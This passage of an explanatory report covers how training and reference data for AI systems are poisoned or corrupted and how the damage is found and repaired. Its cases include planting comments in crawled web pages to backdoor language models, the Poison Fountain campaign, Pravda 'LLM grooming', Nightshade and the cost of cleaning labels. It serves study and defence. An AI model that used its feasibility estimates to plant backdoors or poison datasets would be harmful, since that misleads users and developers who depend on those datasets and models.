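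### Comments under ordinary web pages

Most of the text that language models learn from comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Carlini and colleagues considered it harder to protect than Wikipedia or data from lapsed domains, because there is no trusted original to compare a page with and nobody moderates the whole web. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a stranger's comment on a web page would end up in a training set.

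Researchers examined 181,857 pages from a December 2025 crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. In saved copies of those pages, they replaced the comments with short questions and answers, then ran the pages through the text extraction and filters used for Dolma 3. Extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those got past the filters. Multiplying the three shares gives 0.13% of all pages, about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3. Genuine comments got past the filters only slightly more often (7.2%), so the filters did little to single out planted text. Advertisements would not work for an attacker, because their text doesn't appear in the pages that Common Crawl saves.

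At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages, most of which have no comments, to plant the 250 documents used in Souly and colleagues' backdoor. To avoid harming anyone, the team posted nothing on real websites, so the rate is an estimate. It assumes that every site with comments accepts the attacker's comment and that no moderator or spam filter removes it before the crawler arrives. The true rate is probably lower, perhaps much lower.

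They tested harm separately by training models on text that favoured one of two rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.001% of the training tokens poisoned, their largest model preferred the favoured company in 63.7% of comparisons, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. After further training as a chatbot, the figures were 53.6% and 51.3%.

Poisoning 0.001% of a commercial dataset of 10 trillion tokens would take 100 million tokens, or about two million comments of the length that the team used. If about 4% of posted comments survive extraction and filtering, the attacker would have to post some 50 million. Changing what a model generally favours is therefore far more work than planting a backdoor, if the effect depends on the share of poisoned text rather than the number of comments.

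Graf and colleagues suggest that dataset makers remove comments before filtering, or filter them separately from the page's own text. Current filters mostly evaluate a page as a whole, so a planted comment can get into the dataset because the article above it is good.

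## Reported cases of corrupted and withdrawn datasets

Carlini and colleagues looked for real split-view attacks and found none. Most known tampering was in shared databases that many companies copy from, and the evidence for it is uneven. Some victims published a timeline, while other cases rest on anonymous allegations or on boasts by a campaign's organizers.

### Ransomware samples that did not run

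VirusTotal is a website where anyone can upload a suspicious file and see how dozens of antivirus programs classify it. It also shares the files and results with security companies, which use them to build their own detectors. ATLAS lists a case called VirusTotal Poisoning, which PromptRiskDB dates to 2020. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until they pay.

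AVID (2023), an entry in a public database of AI vulnerabilities, reports that many samples of one ransomware family arrived on VirusTotal within a short time. The samples all contained equivalent text and had the same compile time, and their code was 74% to 98% similar. Somebody had run one ransomware file through a tool that rewrites a program's code to produce many variants. According to PromptRiskDB's *VirusTotal Poisoning*, most of the variants would not run, but several antivirus companies began to classify them as that ransomware anyway.

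The files couldn't run and so couldn't lock anyone's data, which means the labels misled anyone who counted attacks or trained a classifier on the family. According to the case record, the samples poisoned the data used for the companies' models. The record doesn't include a comparison of any model before and after, evidence that a customer was harmed, or an account of a clean-up. The culprit and motive are also unknown, and the files could have come from a rival, a vandal or a student trying out the tool.

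On 6 March 2013, somebody fed Microsoft's automated antivirus system hundreds of harmless files doctored to contain fragments of the patterns that antivirus programs look for. The next day, the system wrongly flagged three harmless programs as malicious, one of them an installer for a Brother printer. *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* (Jia and Batchelder, 2013) reports that this affected hundreds of thousands of customers and that Microsoft corrected the errors within eight hours.

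In their slides, *Immunity from antimalware automation attacks*, the two Microsoft employees, Batchelder and Jia (2013), count about 300 doctored files in the first wave and about 2,000 junk files in a second wave that began in late April. Antivirus companies passed the files on to one another. Two turned up in the August test set of AV-Test, a laboratory that grades antivirus products, so the poisoning had reached both the products and the files used to test them.

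Correcting three false alarms was the smaller part of Microsoft's repair. The company also taught its system to recognise doctored files, required a cryptographic match for one kind of detection, and began monitoring reports from customers' computers for anomalies. Its new rules for sharing samples required a statement of each sample's origin.

Responsibility for the doctored files is still unproven. In 2015 Reuters quoted anonymous former employees of Kaspersky Lab, a Russian antivirus company, who said the company had doctored files to make rivals' products flag harmless software. Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied this and said it had also been a victim in 2012 and that nobody knew who was behind the campaign.

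Kaspersky acknowledges a public experiment in 2010. KrebsOnSecurity (2015), citing Reuters, reports that a German computer magazine created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that Kaspersky considered them malicious. Within a week and a half, up to 14 security companies had declared the files dangerous. Kaspersky's own statement mentions 20 files. Kaspersky said the purpose was to expose companies that copy each other's verdicts without examining the file.

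In the experiment, one false label led to fourteen matching verdicts, which together looked like strong confirmation. This makes shared labels a good target. Researchers who build datasets from VirusTotal's verdicts still face this problem. Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) showed that tiny malicious-looking patterns in harmless files can make antivirus engines label the files as malware, which contaminates datasets built from those labels.

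### A renamed city

OpenStreetMap is a world map that volunteers edit. On 10 August 2018 one user changed the name of New York City to an antisemitic slur and renamed several landmarks after neo-Nazi memes. Volunteers quickly reversed the edits and blocked the user, according to The Map Room's *Anti-Semitic Map Vandalism Strikes Mapbox* (2018). But on 30 August the slur appeared in Snapchat, Foursquare and the app of New York's bike-hire scheme.

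Those services got their maps from Mapbox, a company that combines OpenStreetMap with many other sources. Mapbox's software flagged the edit on 16 August, but a human reviewer approved it by mistake. *Zero tolerance for hate speech*, the company's own account, written by Gundersen, suggests how that can happen. Mapbox reviewed 70,000 changes on an average day and blocked about 50 incidents of vandalism, or one for every 1,400 changes. The software had marked the edit as significant because it affected a major label, but did not treat the wording as a further risk because part of the slur is a common word in legitimate names.

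Users could see the slur for about four hours, and Mapbox removed it 57 minutes after a customer reported it. Mapbox then froze its map updates, suspended the tool its reviewers used and began auditing its whole review process. It also had to check the vandal's other edits. *Hack causes major apps to show anti-Semitic name* (Villarreal, 2018) reports more than 80 attempted changes, all of them blocked except the slur. Mapbox did not say what the work cost.

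An OpenStreetMap representative told TechSpot that the project had fixed the vandalism promptly, but that companies using an old copy might still show it. As with Wikipedia's snapshots, the correction never reached the earlier copies, and the bad edit surfaced 20 days after volunteers had removed it.

The edit was also very easy to notice. TechSpot describes a less obvious case from 2010, in which a vandal invented a town called West Harrisburg and drew its streets across farms and forests. Someone who had never been there would have had no reason to doubt the map.

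### Poison Fountain

Some people now poison data openly to campaign against AI. Poison Fountain, the most ambitious of these projects, launched in January 2026. Website owners who join put hidden links in their pages. A crawler that follows a link receives an almost endless supply of code with logic errors and other bugs, which the organisers hope will end up in training sets.

Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, quotes the Poison Fountain website, which calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and says, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." By that description, the poisoning is untargeted. An anonymous member told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the people behind the project work for major US AI companies, but there is no other source for that claim.

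Faulty code works better as poison than the gibberish used in the training experiments, because code with a subtle bug looks much like good code. But a developer can test code by running it, which isn't possible with a birth year.

The project's supporters hope to serve a terabyte of poison a day by the end of 2026. At about four bytes per token, that is 250 billion tokens a day, enough to match a training set of 10 trillion tokens in 40 days. The comparison overstates the project's effect, which depends on the unknown amount of poison left after developers remove duplicates and filter the rest.

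The idea has spread. *Discourse Poison Fountain* is an add-on that puts the hidden links into every page of a forum running the Discourse software. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) reported in August that a Reddit group about data poisoning, created in January, had 46,000 followers. The article doesn't connect the group to Poison Fountain, so the number is better evidence of interest in poisoning than of the project's size.

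None of these accounts includes a measurement of the effect on a trained model. To measure that effect in their own products, AI companies would have to train matching models without the corrupted data. Only they could do this, and a company that found damage would have little reason to announce it.

### Wrong answers within a day

AdNews credits the Reddit campaigners with one visible success. In June 2026, users posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies after a bite from the vice-president, whose age they gave as 205. For a while, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary stated that Trump had died of rabies on 7 June. The summary appears to have been corrected since.

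Search summaries and many chatbots use the live web as a reference dataset. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* describes a technology journalist who spent 20 minutes making a web page that named him the best hot-dog eater in his profession. Less than 24 hours later, leading chatbots were repeating the claim. Although the post's title mentions training data, the chatbots almost certainly found the page by searching, because a day is far too short for several companies to collect a page, train on it and release the result.

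Marketing firms do similar work for money. They write or edit web pages so that chatbots will pick up a client's message, and they call this generative engine optimisation.

The difference between search and training matters most for repair. If a false answer comes from a search, the search engine can drop the page and the answer should change, but deleting the page doesn't correct a model that has already learned the falsehood. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, calls a full retrain the only remedy. This is slightly overstated, since the backdoor that Souly and colleagues planted slowly weakened when they continued training on clean text.

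### How often chatbots repeat the Pravda network

The Pravda network is a large group of automated websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. It published about 3.6 million articles in 2024, but hardly anyone reads them. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, concluded for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, that chatbots are the intended audience. They quote a Moscow-based propagandist who told Russian officials that pushing such stories could "change worldwide AI". The researchers who coined "LLM grooming" for this tactic refer only to a "potential intent" in their Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

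Several teams have since asked chatbots about false or contested Russian claims, and their results differ widely. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues tested the Pravda network's claims six weeks after NewsGuard published its audit, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). The British think tank Demos used claims from another Russian outlet, a fake human rights organisation under EU sanctions. Nilsson-Julien reported Demos's findings in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* (2026). The Global Disinformation Index, a non-profit, covered Kremlin-aligned sites in general in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026).

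| Audit | Systems tested | What counted | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | Ten chatbots | Repeated the false claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | Four chatbots | Supported the false claim | 5% |
| Demos, reported by Nilsson-Julien, July 2026 | Five models | Endorsed the claim or treated it as a legitimate view | 16.6% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Two models | Repeated the claim, with or without a warning | About 70% |

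The figures differ partly because the teams counted different things. GDI's figure includes answers that repeated a claim and then warned the reader about it. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 presented it as true in 28% and Mistral Large, a French model, in 48%, or about 20% and 34% of all answers. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of similarly combining answers that presented a claim as true with answers that warned about it, using obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and not publishing the full set of prompts.

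The choice of questions matters even more. GDI deliberately asked about data voids, which are subjects that reliable sources hardly cover. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. According to GDI, it had not. Some of Mistral's eight answers stated the capture as fact, while others reported no evidence for it.

Alyukov and colleagues put 13 prompts to four chatbots, running four sessions of each chatbot in Manchester and four in Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 supported the false claim, and the reported percentages imply that 14 of those came from Google's Gemini. The answers cited Pravda sites 34 times, but only four of those citations supported the falsehood. All 34 appeared in answers to the ten narrow prompts, and none in answers to the three prompts about widely debunked stories.

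They conclude from this that chatbots cite Pravda because nothing better is available, and that manipulation explains little. The first claim is convincing, but the second doesn't follow from it. A propagandist who wants to be quoted has good reason to publish on subjects nobody else covers, and they concede that some voids may be deliberate. Their reassurance about ordinary users is sounder, since few people ask about biological laboratories in Armenia. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that when journalists at the German broadcaster NDR put 30 questions to chatbots, Pravda appeared as a source in only two cases.

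Blocking the sites may be less effective than it seems. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude and compared 34 pairs of answers. Sites on the list appeared in the search results for 30 of the answers produced without the list and for one produced with it, but the number of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed (10 and 13 of the 34). A plausible explanation is that other sites had already copied the claims. The sample is too small to prove that blocking is useless.

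### Pravda pages in training data

All four audits tested finished systems, most or all of which could search the web, so none can show what the models had learned in training. DFRLab instead examined possible training data by looking for Pravda pages in the Common Crawl archive. The archive held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later.

The growth is rapid, but the share is still tiny. Each monthly release of Common Crawl has roughly two billion pages, so even if all 40,000 were in a single release, they would make up 0.002% of it. Their share of the text on a narrow topic, such as a minor Ukrainian village, could be much higher.

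DFRLab tested whether models absorb propaganda by giving Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model, the first sentence of an article and letting it continue. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda pages existed, so DFRLab had to use older propaganda. The model reproduced almost word for word a 2023 article about supposed US biolabs in Ukraine by the Russian state broadcaster RT. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. It had also archived nearly 10,000 pages from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but the model did not reproduce any of the text DFRLab tried from that site.

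DFRLab takes the second result as evidence that a page can be in the archive without reaching a model. That may be right, but models tend to memorise text that is repeated often in their training data, so they could have trained on these pages without being able to recite them. A model that can complete RT's article might also still answer a question about biolabs correctly, which DFRLab didn't test. The group's claim that Pravda's pages will "almost certainly" skew future models is a forecast.

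Common Crawl archived pages from Chinese public relations firms without their text, because the sites load it with a script that the crawler doesn't run. Hershkovitz points to another route for Pravda, whose material has got into several language editions of Wikipedia.

The best-documented damage from Russian propaganda in a training set so far is the loss of good text that one developer discarded while trying to remove the propaganda. *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026) describes an open model for 34 European languages built by Tilde, a Latvian company. Tilde blocked sites known for propaganda but still found a lot of it in its Russian text. It then used software to sort the remaining Russian documents into 200 topics, and removed the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT people.

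They lost about 5% of their Russian documents this way, or about 4 billion tokens if those documents were of average length. Much of that must have been honest history and accurate reporting. They could use software to identify a document's subject but not to check whether it was true, so they treated whole subjects as suspect. The outcome for the accurate documents was the same as for the 999,900 correct records in the million-record table, and nobody had to show that the propagandists were targeting AI.

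### Artists, Nightshade and LightShed

Nightshade, a free program that the University of Chicago released in 2024, lets artists poison their own pictures before they post them. It makes changes that people barely notice but mislead an image generator in training, so that the model learns something about cats from a picture of a dog, for example. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2024) found in *Nightshade* that fewer than 100 altered pictures could corrupt what Stable Diffusion XL, a leading generator at the time, produced for a chosen word. When they attacked enough different words, the model's pictures got worse in general.

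Researchers have measured Nightshade's effect on trained models, but not Poison Fountain's. They trained those models themselves, so their results don't show how many altered pictures have reached a commercial generator or what effect they had on it.

Developers can also undo the changes. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) treated pictures with Nightshade and trained a neural network to recognise the difference between the original and treated versions. The network identified treated pictures with 99.98% accuracy, and could then estimate the alteration and remove it. The researchers presented the work as a warning to artists not to rely on tools like Nightshade.

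Any poisoning tool distributed to thousands of supporters is also available to defenders, who can generate as many examples as they need to train a detector. They can do the same with Poison Fountain's stream of faulty code. They have no such examples to train on when a saboteur secretly changes 100 birth years.

### Poisoning as protest

The artists argue that AI companies copied their pictures without consent or payment, that lawsuits take years, and that they can't withdraw a picture from a finished model. They also argue that altering their own work harms only those who take it without permission. Nightshade's makers say they don't want to break models, but to make unlicensed pictures so costly to use that companies would rather pay for a licence. This uses the wasted effort in MITRE's definition as a bargaining tool.

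Poison Fountain's organisers believe that AI endangers humanity, that regulation comes too late because the technology has already spread, and that only weapons are left.

The main objection to poisoning is that it may harm the wrong people. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* points out that the big AI companies filter and review their data, while hospitals, banks and government agencies often use narrower datasets with fewer checks. DFRLab expects poisoned web text to hurt small developers and makers of open models most, since they rely on public archives and filter less. Poisoning can also hurt users who never copied anyone's pictures. For example, anyone who asked DuckDuckGo in June whether the president was alive may have got a false answer.

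The makers of the Discourse add-on have partly addressed this problem. By default, the forum's robots.txt file, which lists pages that crawlers should not visit, includes the pages containing the poison, so only crawlers that ignore the file will collect it. This protects the operators of crawlers that follow robots.txt, but not a student who later downloads a dataset collected by a crawler that ignored it.

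Data poisoning is easiest to defend when artists poison only their own pictures, and hardest when someone posts invented news on a public forum. If Poison Fountain's organisers are right about the danger of AI, some harm to bystanders might be justified, but only if the poison slows AI down, and there is no evidence yet that it does.

### LAION-5B, withdrawn over one link in 1.8 million

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that he had found 3,226 suspected images of child sexual abuse through the links in LAION-5B, a public list of about 5.85 billion images. That is roughly one in 1.8 million. LAION, the German non-profit that publishes the list, took it and the older LAION-400M offline. This was the largest disruption to a public dataset, though no one alleged sabotage.

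The cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, appeared at the end of August 2024, more than eight months later, with 2,236 links removed. LAION's staff could not lawfully collect and inspect the pictures, so they compared their list with links and hashes supplied by child-protection organisations such as the Internet Watch Foundation. Many of the removed links were probably dead by then.

LAION withdrew all five billion links in its dataset after 3,226 were identified as suspected child sexual abuse material. It had legal and moral reasons that don't apply to ordinary errors, and no owner would withdraw a dataset of that size over 3,226 inaccurate captions. LAION considered even one such image unacceptable, however small the share, and it could not say which of the remaining links were safe. The maintainers of the Linux kernel similarly reviewed every past contribution from a university after its researchers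 had submitted deliberately flawed code.

LAION reissued the list and asked researchers to switch to the new version, but copies of the original were already on other people's disks, and models trained on it were in use around the world.

### Cases that nobody reports

People noticed most of these cases because the poisoner was careless or wanted attention. The VirusTotal samples all had the same compile time, the New York vandal chose a conspicuous word, and the Reddit campaigners publish their plans. The forum notice *Have you spotted vandalism on openstreetmap.org?* says that most vandalism on the map is found and reverted quickly, but volunteers can only judge this from the vandalism they have found.

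The number of known cases is therefore weak evidence of how common poisoning is. It would be low whether careful saboteurs were very rare or were numerous and skilled enough to avoid detection. Even surveys of the field list few cases. Hershkovitz gives four prominent real-world examples, and two of them were research. One covers the attacks on Wikipedia and LAION, and the other is an attack on a model for dosing the drug warfarin.

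People who report cases often have an interest in the outcome. A security company has reason to play down its own errors, and a firm that sells ratings of news sites benefits from concern about propaganda. Campaigners gain from seeming effective, and Alyukov and colleagues note that the people running Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

Harm is hard to establish even in a confirmed case. Security executives told Reuters that antivirus programs raise false alarms for many reasons and that companies catch many incidents after only a few customers are affected, so it is hard to say how much damage deliberate tampering did. Microsoft's engineers had their own records and knew what kind of file to look for. They searched three months of data for signs that somebody had exploited the weakness to target a particular program and found six suspicious events,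 but could not tell whether any of them was an attack.

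## What it costs to find and correct bad records

Once an owner learns of tampering, somebody has to search the dataset for suspicious records, check each one against some evidence, and correct those that are wrong. Any model trained on the data may need retraining. Until this is finished, users either wait or keep using the data at their own risk.

The work of searching grows with the size of the dataset, and the work of checking grows with the number of suspect records, most of which turn out to be fine. The work of correction depends on the number of bad records, so it is small for the million-record table. The birth certificate that proves 1975 wrong also gives the right year. Retraining takes about the same amount of compute whether 100 records were bad or 10,000.

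### Pedestrians missing from KITTI

KITTI is a public collection of street scenes that researchers use to train and test software for self-driving cars. Its labels mark pedestrians with rectangular boxes. In *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025) measured how many of these boxes were missing or badly placed and how much human work the check took. They call their method REC√D, short for "rechecked".

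The team had crowdworkers relabel the people in 1,497 KITTI images from scratch. Some workers drew boxes, and others answered simple questions about each box, such as whether it contained a real human. The original labels had 896 pedestrians. When the team counted only figures at least 25 pixels tall that the workers clearly agreed on, and left out areas that KITTI marks as not fully labelled, they found 206 pedestrians with a missing or inaccurate box, which they report as 18% of labels. Without these limits, the count rose to 862, or 49%. Many of the extra pedestrians are tiny figures that KITTI's makers never set out to label, so 18% is the fairer measure of their mistakes.

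Nobody tampered with KITTI. Honest errors in a well-known dataset were about 1,800 times as common as the planted errors in the million-record table.

Drawing one box took 44 seconds of human work. In the simplest check, 11 people each said whether a box contained a pedestrian, which took 37.87 seconds in total, or about 3.4 seconds per person. The most thorough check used about 48 answers and took 125 seconds. The workers earned €4.50 an hour, so the simplest check cost about 5 cents and the most thorough about 16.

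To save work, Penquitt and colleagues let software propose the boxes and asked people only to check them. This method found hundreds of errors in less time than people needed just to draw boxes. But in the main test, one object detector missed 21% of the 330 errors and the other missed 44%. When the test also included very small pedestrians, up to 66% of the errors went unnoticed.

The software missed small pedestrians because few were labelled in its own training data. A detector trained on a faulty dataset can miss the same kinds of objects that the dataset leaves unlabelled, and this could also happen with a poisoned dataset. Omissions are also harder to find than wrong entries, since a reviewer can check an existing box by looking at it but has to search the whole image for a missing one.

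The 37.87-second check introduced several hundred new errors, and Penquitt and colleagues conclude that low-quality checking adds more errors than it removes. With only 11 quick answers per box, a close vote can easily come out wrong by chance.

### Ten thousand suspects for 95 bad records

Suppose the owner of the million-record table has software that flags 95% of bad records and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. It flags 95 of the 100 bad records and 9,999 of the 999,900 good ones, or 10,094 in total. Checking these at 37.87 seconds each takes about 106 hours, compared with about 10,500 hours for all million records.

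The time per check is for image labels and could be far too low for other data. If a clerk needs ten minutes to look up a birth certificate, checking the 10,094 suspect records would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly a year's work for one person.

The table shows how the work changes with the number of bad records and the quality of the software.

| Bad records | Share caught | Good records wrongly flagged | Suspects | Bad records left | Hours of checking |
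|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95% | 1% | 10,094 | 5 | 106 |
| 500 | 95% | 1% | 10,470 | 25 | 110 |
| None | – | 1% | 10,000 | 0 | 105 |
| 100 | 95% | 0.1% | 1,095 | 5 | 12 |
| 100 | 34% | 1% | 10,033 | 66 | 106 |

False alarms account for nearly all the work. Cutting them to a tenth saves about 94 hours, while the number of bad records hardly affects the total. Responding to a false rumour of tampering takes the owner 105 hours, almost as long as responding to a real attack. The fifth row uses the worst miss rate from the KITTI study. The owner spends as many hours as in the first row but is left with 66 bad records instead of five.

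Removing 95 of the 100 bad records lowers the chance that a result based on 10,000 randomly chosen records includes a bad one, from 63% to about 5%. The owner doesn't know the risk has fallen this far, however, because the review doesn't show how many bad records the software missed.

These figures also hold only if the checkers never make a mistake. If they wrongly "correct" 1% of the good records they see, they add 100 errors while fixing about 94, leaving the table slightly worse. Checking every record is the most expensive option and would also do the most damage, adding about 10,000 errors at the same error rate.

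Checking each proposed change a second time solves most of this problem, since the checkers in this example would propose only about 194. Penquitt and colleagues measured 78 seconds for a longer check with about 33 answers, so checking all the changes this way would take a little over four hours. A second check would work less well for ambiguous records, where a second group of people may make the same mistake.

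### Which records to check first

Few owners can afford to check every suspect, so researchers have looked for the best order in which to check them. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, train a model on the faulty data and use its predictions to give each record a score:

priority = surprise at the given label − uncertainty about the record

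Both terms come from the probabilities the model assigns to the possible labels. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the given label's probability, and uncertainty is the entropy of all the probabilities, which is highest when all labels are equally probable. Suppose a photograph has the label "cat", but the model assigns a 98% probability to "dog" and the rest to "cat". The surprise is 3.9 and the uncertainty 0.1, so the score is 3.8. For a blurred photograph to which the model assigns equal probabilities of "cat" and "dog", both terms are 0.7 and the score is zero. The clear mistake comes first for review because one reviewer can settle it, whereas the blurred photograph might need five opinions.

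Bernhardt and colleagues tested this in simulations with real human labels. One set had 10,000 ordinary photographs, each labelled by about 51 people, and the other had 26,684 chest X-rays. The simulated reviewers sometimes disagreed or got a label wrong, as the real labellers had. The sets started at 85% and about 87% correct, and the modest improvement to 90% took 2.5 times fewer new labels with ranking than with random order for the photographs and 3 times fewer for the X-rays. At best, ranking was four times as effective as random order. *ActiveLab* (2023) reports even better results with a method that also accounts for each labeller's reliability.

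Ranking helps more when errors are rare, provided the model can recognise them. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) studied the review of a system's answers, not training records, with enough staff to check 20% of the answers. Random checking left 80% of the wrong answers, ranking by risk left 60.5%, and a perfect ranking would have left 60%. Those figures imply that about half of all the answers were wrong, so the staff could not have checked most of the errors under any ranking. In the million-record table, a perfect ranking would let one person check all 100 bad records in about an hour.

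No ranking is that good, and the published tests used data with far more errors. In one test by Bernhardt and colleagues, 40% of labels were wrong, and at least 87% of the images the ranking picked out were mislabelled. In the worked example, fewer than 1% of the suspects are bad. Reviewers who find one error in a hundred records may also stop paying attention, an effect that none of these simulations includes.

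Bernhardt and colleagues warn that when errors follow a consistent pattern, the model may learn the pattern and no longer flag the errors. A careful poisoner could exploit this weakness too. If someone relabels huskies as malamutes in every photograph from one town, a model trained on those photographs may also label those huskies as malamutes.

They also recommend cleaning the test data before the training data. In one experiment with 40% of the test labels wrong, a model with a true accuracy of 65.8% scored 46.5%, and one with a true accuracy of 69.9% scored 45.9%. A company relying on those scores would have chosen the worse model. After reviewers relabelled 10% of the test set, the better model scored higher, though by less than 0.1 points. Test sets are usually much smaller than training sets, so cleaning them is often the cheapest repair.

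### What language models change

Language models can read records for much less than people charge. The prices below are for labelling short texts, such as reviews, and come from *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* (2025), *From LLM-anation to LLM-orchestrator* (2025), *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) and *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026). The last column shows the price multiplied by a million.

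| Source | Who labels | Price per record | Price for a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | A GPT model | $0.0012 | $1,160 |
| *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* | A model on the researchers' own computers | At most $0.0025 | $2,500 |
| *Hide and Seek in Noise Labels* | ChatGPT | Under $0.003 | Under $3,000 |
| *From LLM-anation to LLM-orchestrator* | OpenAI's o1 | $0.017 | $16,560 |
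| *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* | OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro | $0.36 | $360,000 |
| *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* | Three crowdworkers | £0.41 | £410,000 |

The price for o1 is probably an underestimate, because it covers only 20 tokens of output per review and users also pay for reasoning they don't see.

At these prices, an owner could screen all million records with a cheap model for about $2,500, then recheck 10,094 suspects with an expensive one for about $3,600. Language models therefore save money on records that contain the evidence needed to judge them, such as an angry review labelled "positive". If a table gives somebody's birth year as 1975 instead of 1957, a model can't detect the error from the table alone, so the clerk still has to find the certificate.

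When errors are rare, a checker's accuracy matters more than its price. If the owner accepts its changes without review, the dataset gets worse whenever the percentage of good records wrongly changed exceeds the percentage of records that were originally bad. For the million-record table, that limit is 0.01%, or one wrong change per 10,000 good records.

*Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model greatly reduced the checking needed on data with far more errors. FOLIO and MALLS are collections of English sentences translated into formal logic, used to test language models. Two reviewers checked 275 items from one and 100 from the other, and found about 42% of the translations wrong in each sample. The team then used a language model to check each translation, rewrite those it marked as wrong and send the most doubtful to a simulated reviewer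 who never made mistakes. With Google's Gemma 4, the FOLIO sample reached 90% accuracy after the reviewer had checked 20% of it, and the MALLS sample after 5%. Without a model, the reviewer would have had to check 76% of the items, chosen at random, to reach the same accuracy.

Most of the improvement must have come from the model's rewriting, not from its choice of what to check. The MALLS sample had 42 wrong translations, and a person who checks five can correct at most five, so the model must have repaired most of the others itself.

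That is worthwhile when 42% of the records are wrong. Brunello and colleagues also ran the method on 213 translations that were already correct, and it spoiled up to 5% of them, which they describe as limited. But in a table with 999,900 correct records and 100 wrong ones, spoiling even 1% of the correct records would add about 10,000 errors to remove 100.

In *ACT as Human*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, label six datasets of images and text and estimate how likely each label was to be wrong. People then checked the labels most likely to be wrong according to the model, which made up 10% to 34% of the total, depending on the dataset. For five of the six datasets, models trained on the resulting labels came within two percentage points of models trained entirely on human labels.

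The paper's figure of "up to 90%" savings in human costs applies to labelling a new dataset from scratch, and it comes from the dataset where people checked the fewest records. Lin and colleagues also set the number of checks equal to GPT-4o's actual error rate, which they knew because they already had the human labels. An owner without those labels would have to guess the rate. GPT-4o mislabelled 11.5% of the pictures in one standard collection. If it made mistakes at that rate while relabelling a dataset that was 99.99% correct, it would add far more errors than it removed. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but to avoid making such a dataset worse they would have to mislabel no more than one record in 10,000.

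Cheap labels can also make a classifier's errors harder to find. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, 25,000 labels from a language model cost $29, and three of four classifiers did better with them than with a smaller set of human labels that cost $316. But the classifiers trained on machine labels were more often confident when they were wrong, making 11% to 39% of their errors with over 90% confidence, depending on the language model, compared with 2% to 14% for those trained on human labels. Many companies send only low-confidence cases to human reviewers, who would then see fewer of the errors.

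### Rechecking 435 changes to Linux

The best-documented repair after a loss of trust was to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. Volunteers and companies propose changes to the kernel, and its maintainers review them. In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used two false names to submit changes, some deliberately flawed, to see whether the maintainers would accept them.

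Maintainers accepted none of the flawed changes described in *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Mason, Rostedt and colleagues, 2021). Of the five submissions, they rejected three, ignored one and accepted one, which turned out to be correct because its author had misunderstood the code and failed to break it.

In April 2021, the university sent a new batch of poor changes, and many developers suspected another experiment. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, asked the community to stop accepting the university's work. The next day, in *[PATCH 000/190] Revertion of all of the umn.edu commits*, he proposed removing its past changes until someone had rechecked them.

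Reviewers went through 435 changes in about two weeks. They found that 349 were correct and 39 needed fixing. Other developers had already fixed 25 more, and the remaining 22 were obsolete, older than the research group or withdrawn. One of the 39 was the correct change from the experiment, which the maintainers removed because its author had used a false name.

About 9% of the changes needed action, and almost all of those were apparently honest mistakes. It's hard to say whether 9% is a lot, because nobody rechecked 435 changes from another contributor for comparison. The review did leave the kernel with fewer bugs, and the owner of a dataset with many ordinary errors can expect a similar benefit from checking it.

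Correcting these changes took more work than correcting a birth year would. Kroah-Hartman (2021), in *[PATCH 00/69] "Revert and fix properly" patch series based on umn.edu re-review*, lists seven changes that developers only had to remove and 31 that they had to remove and rewrite properly. Mott, in *Linux 5.13 Release Candidate 3 Fixes 37 Patches From Banned University*, quotes Kroah-Hartman thanking over 80 developers for their help. Nobody published how many hours the work took. Mason and colleagues call the time of reviewers and maintainers the community's scarcest resource.

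The search took little effort because every change to the kernel carries a name and an email address, so the reviewers had a list of suspect addresses within days. The list missed one address, which a visiting student had used to send four changes. The university named it in its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021).

### Training the model again

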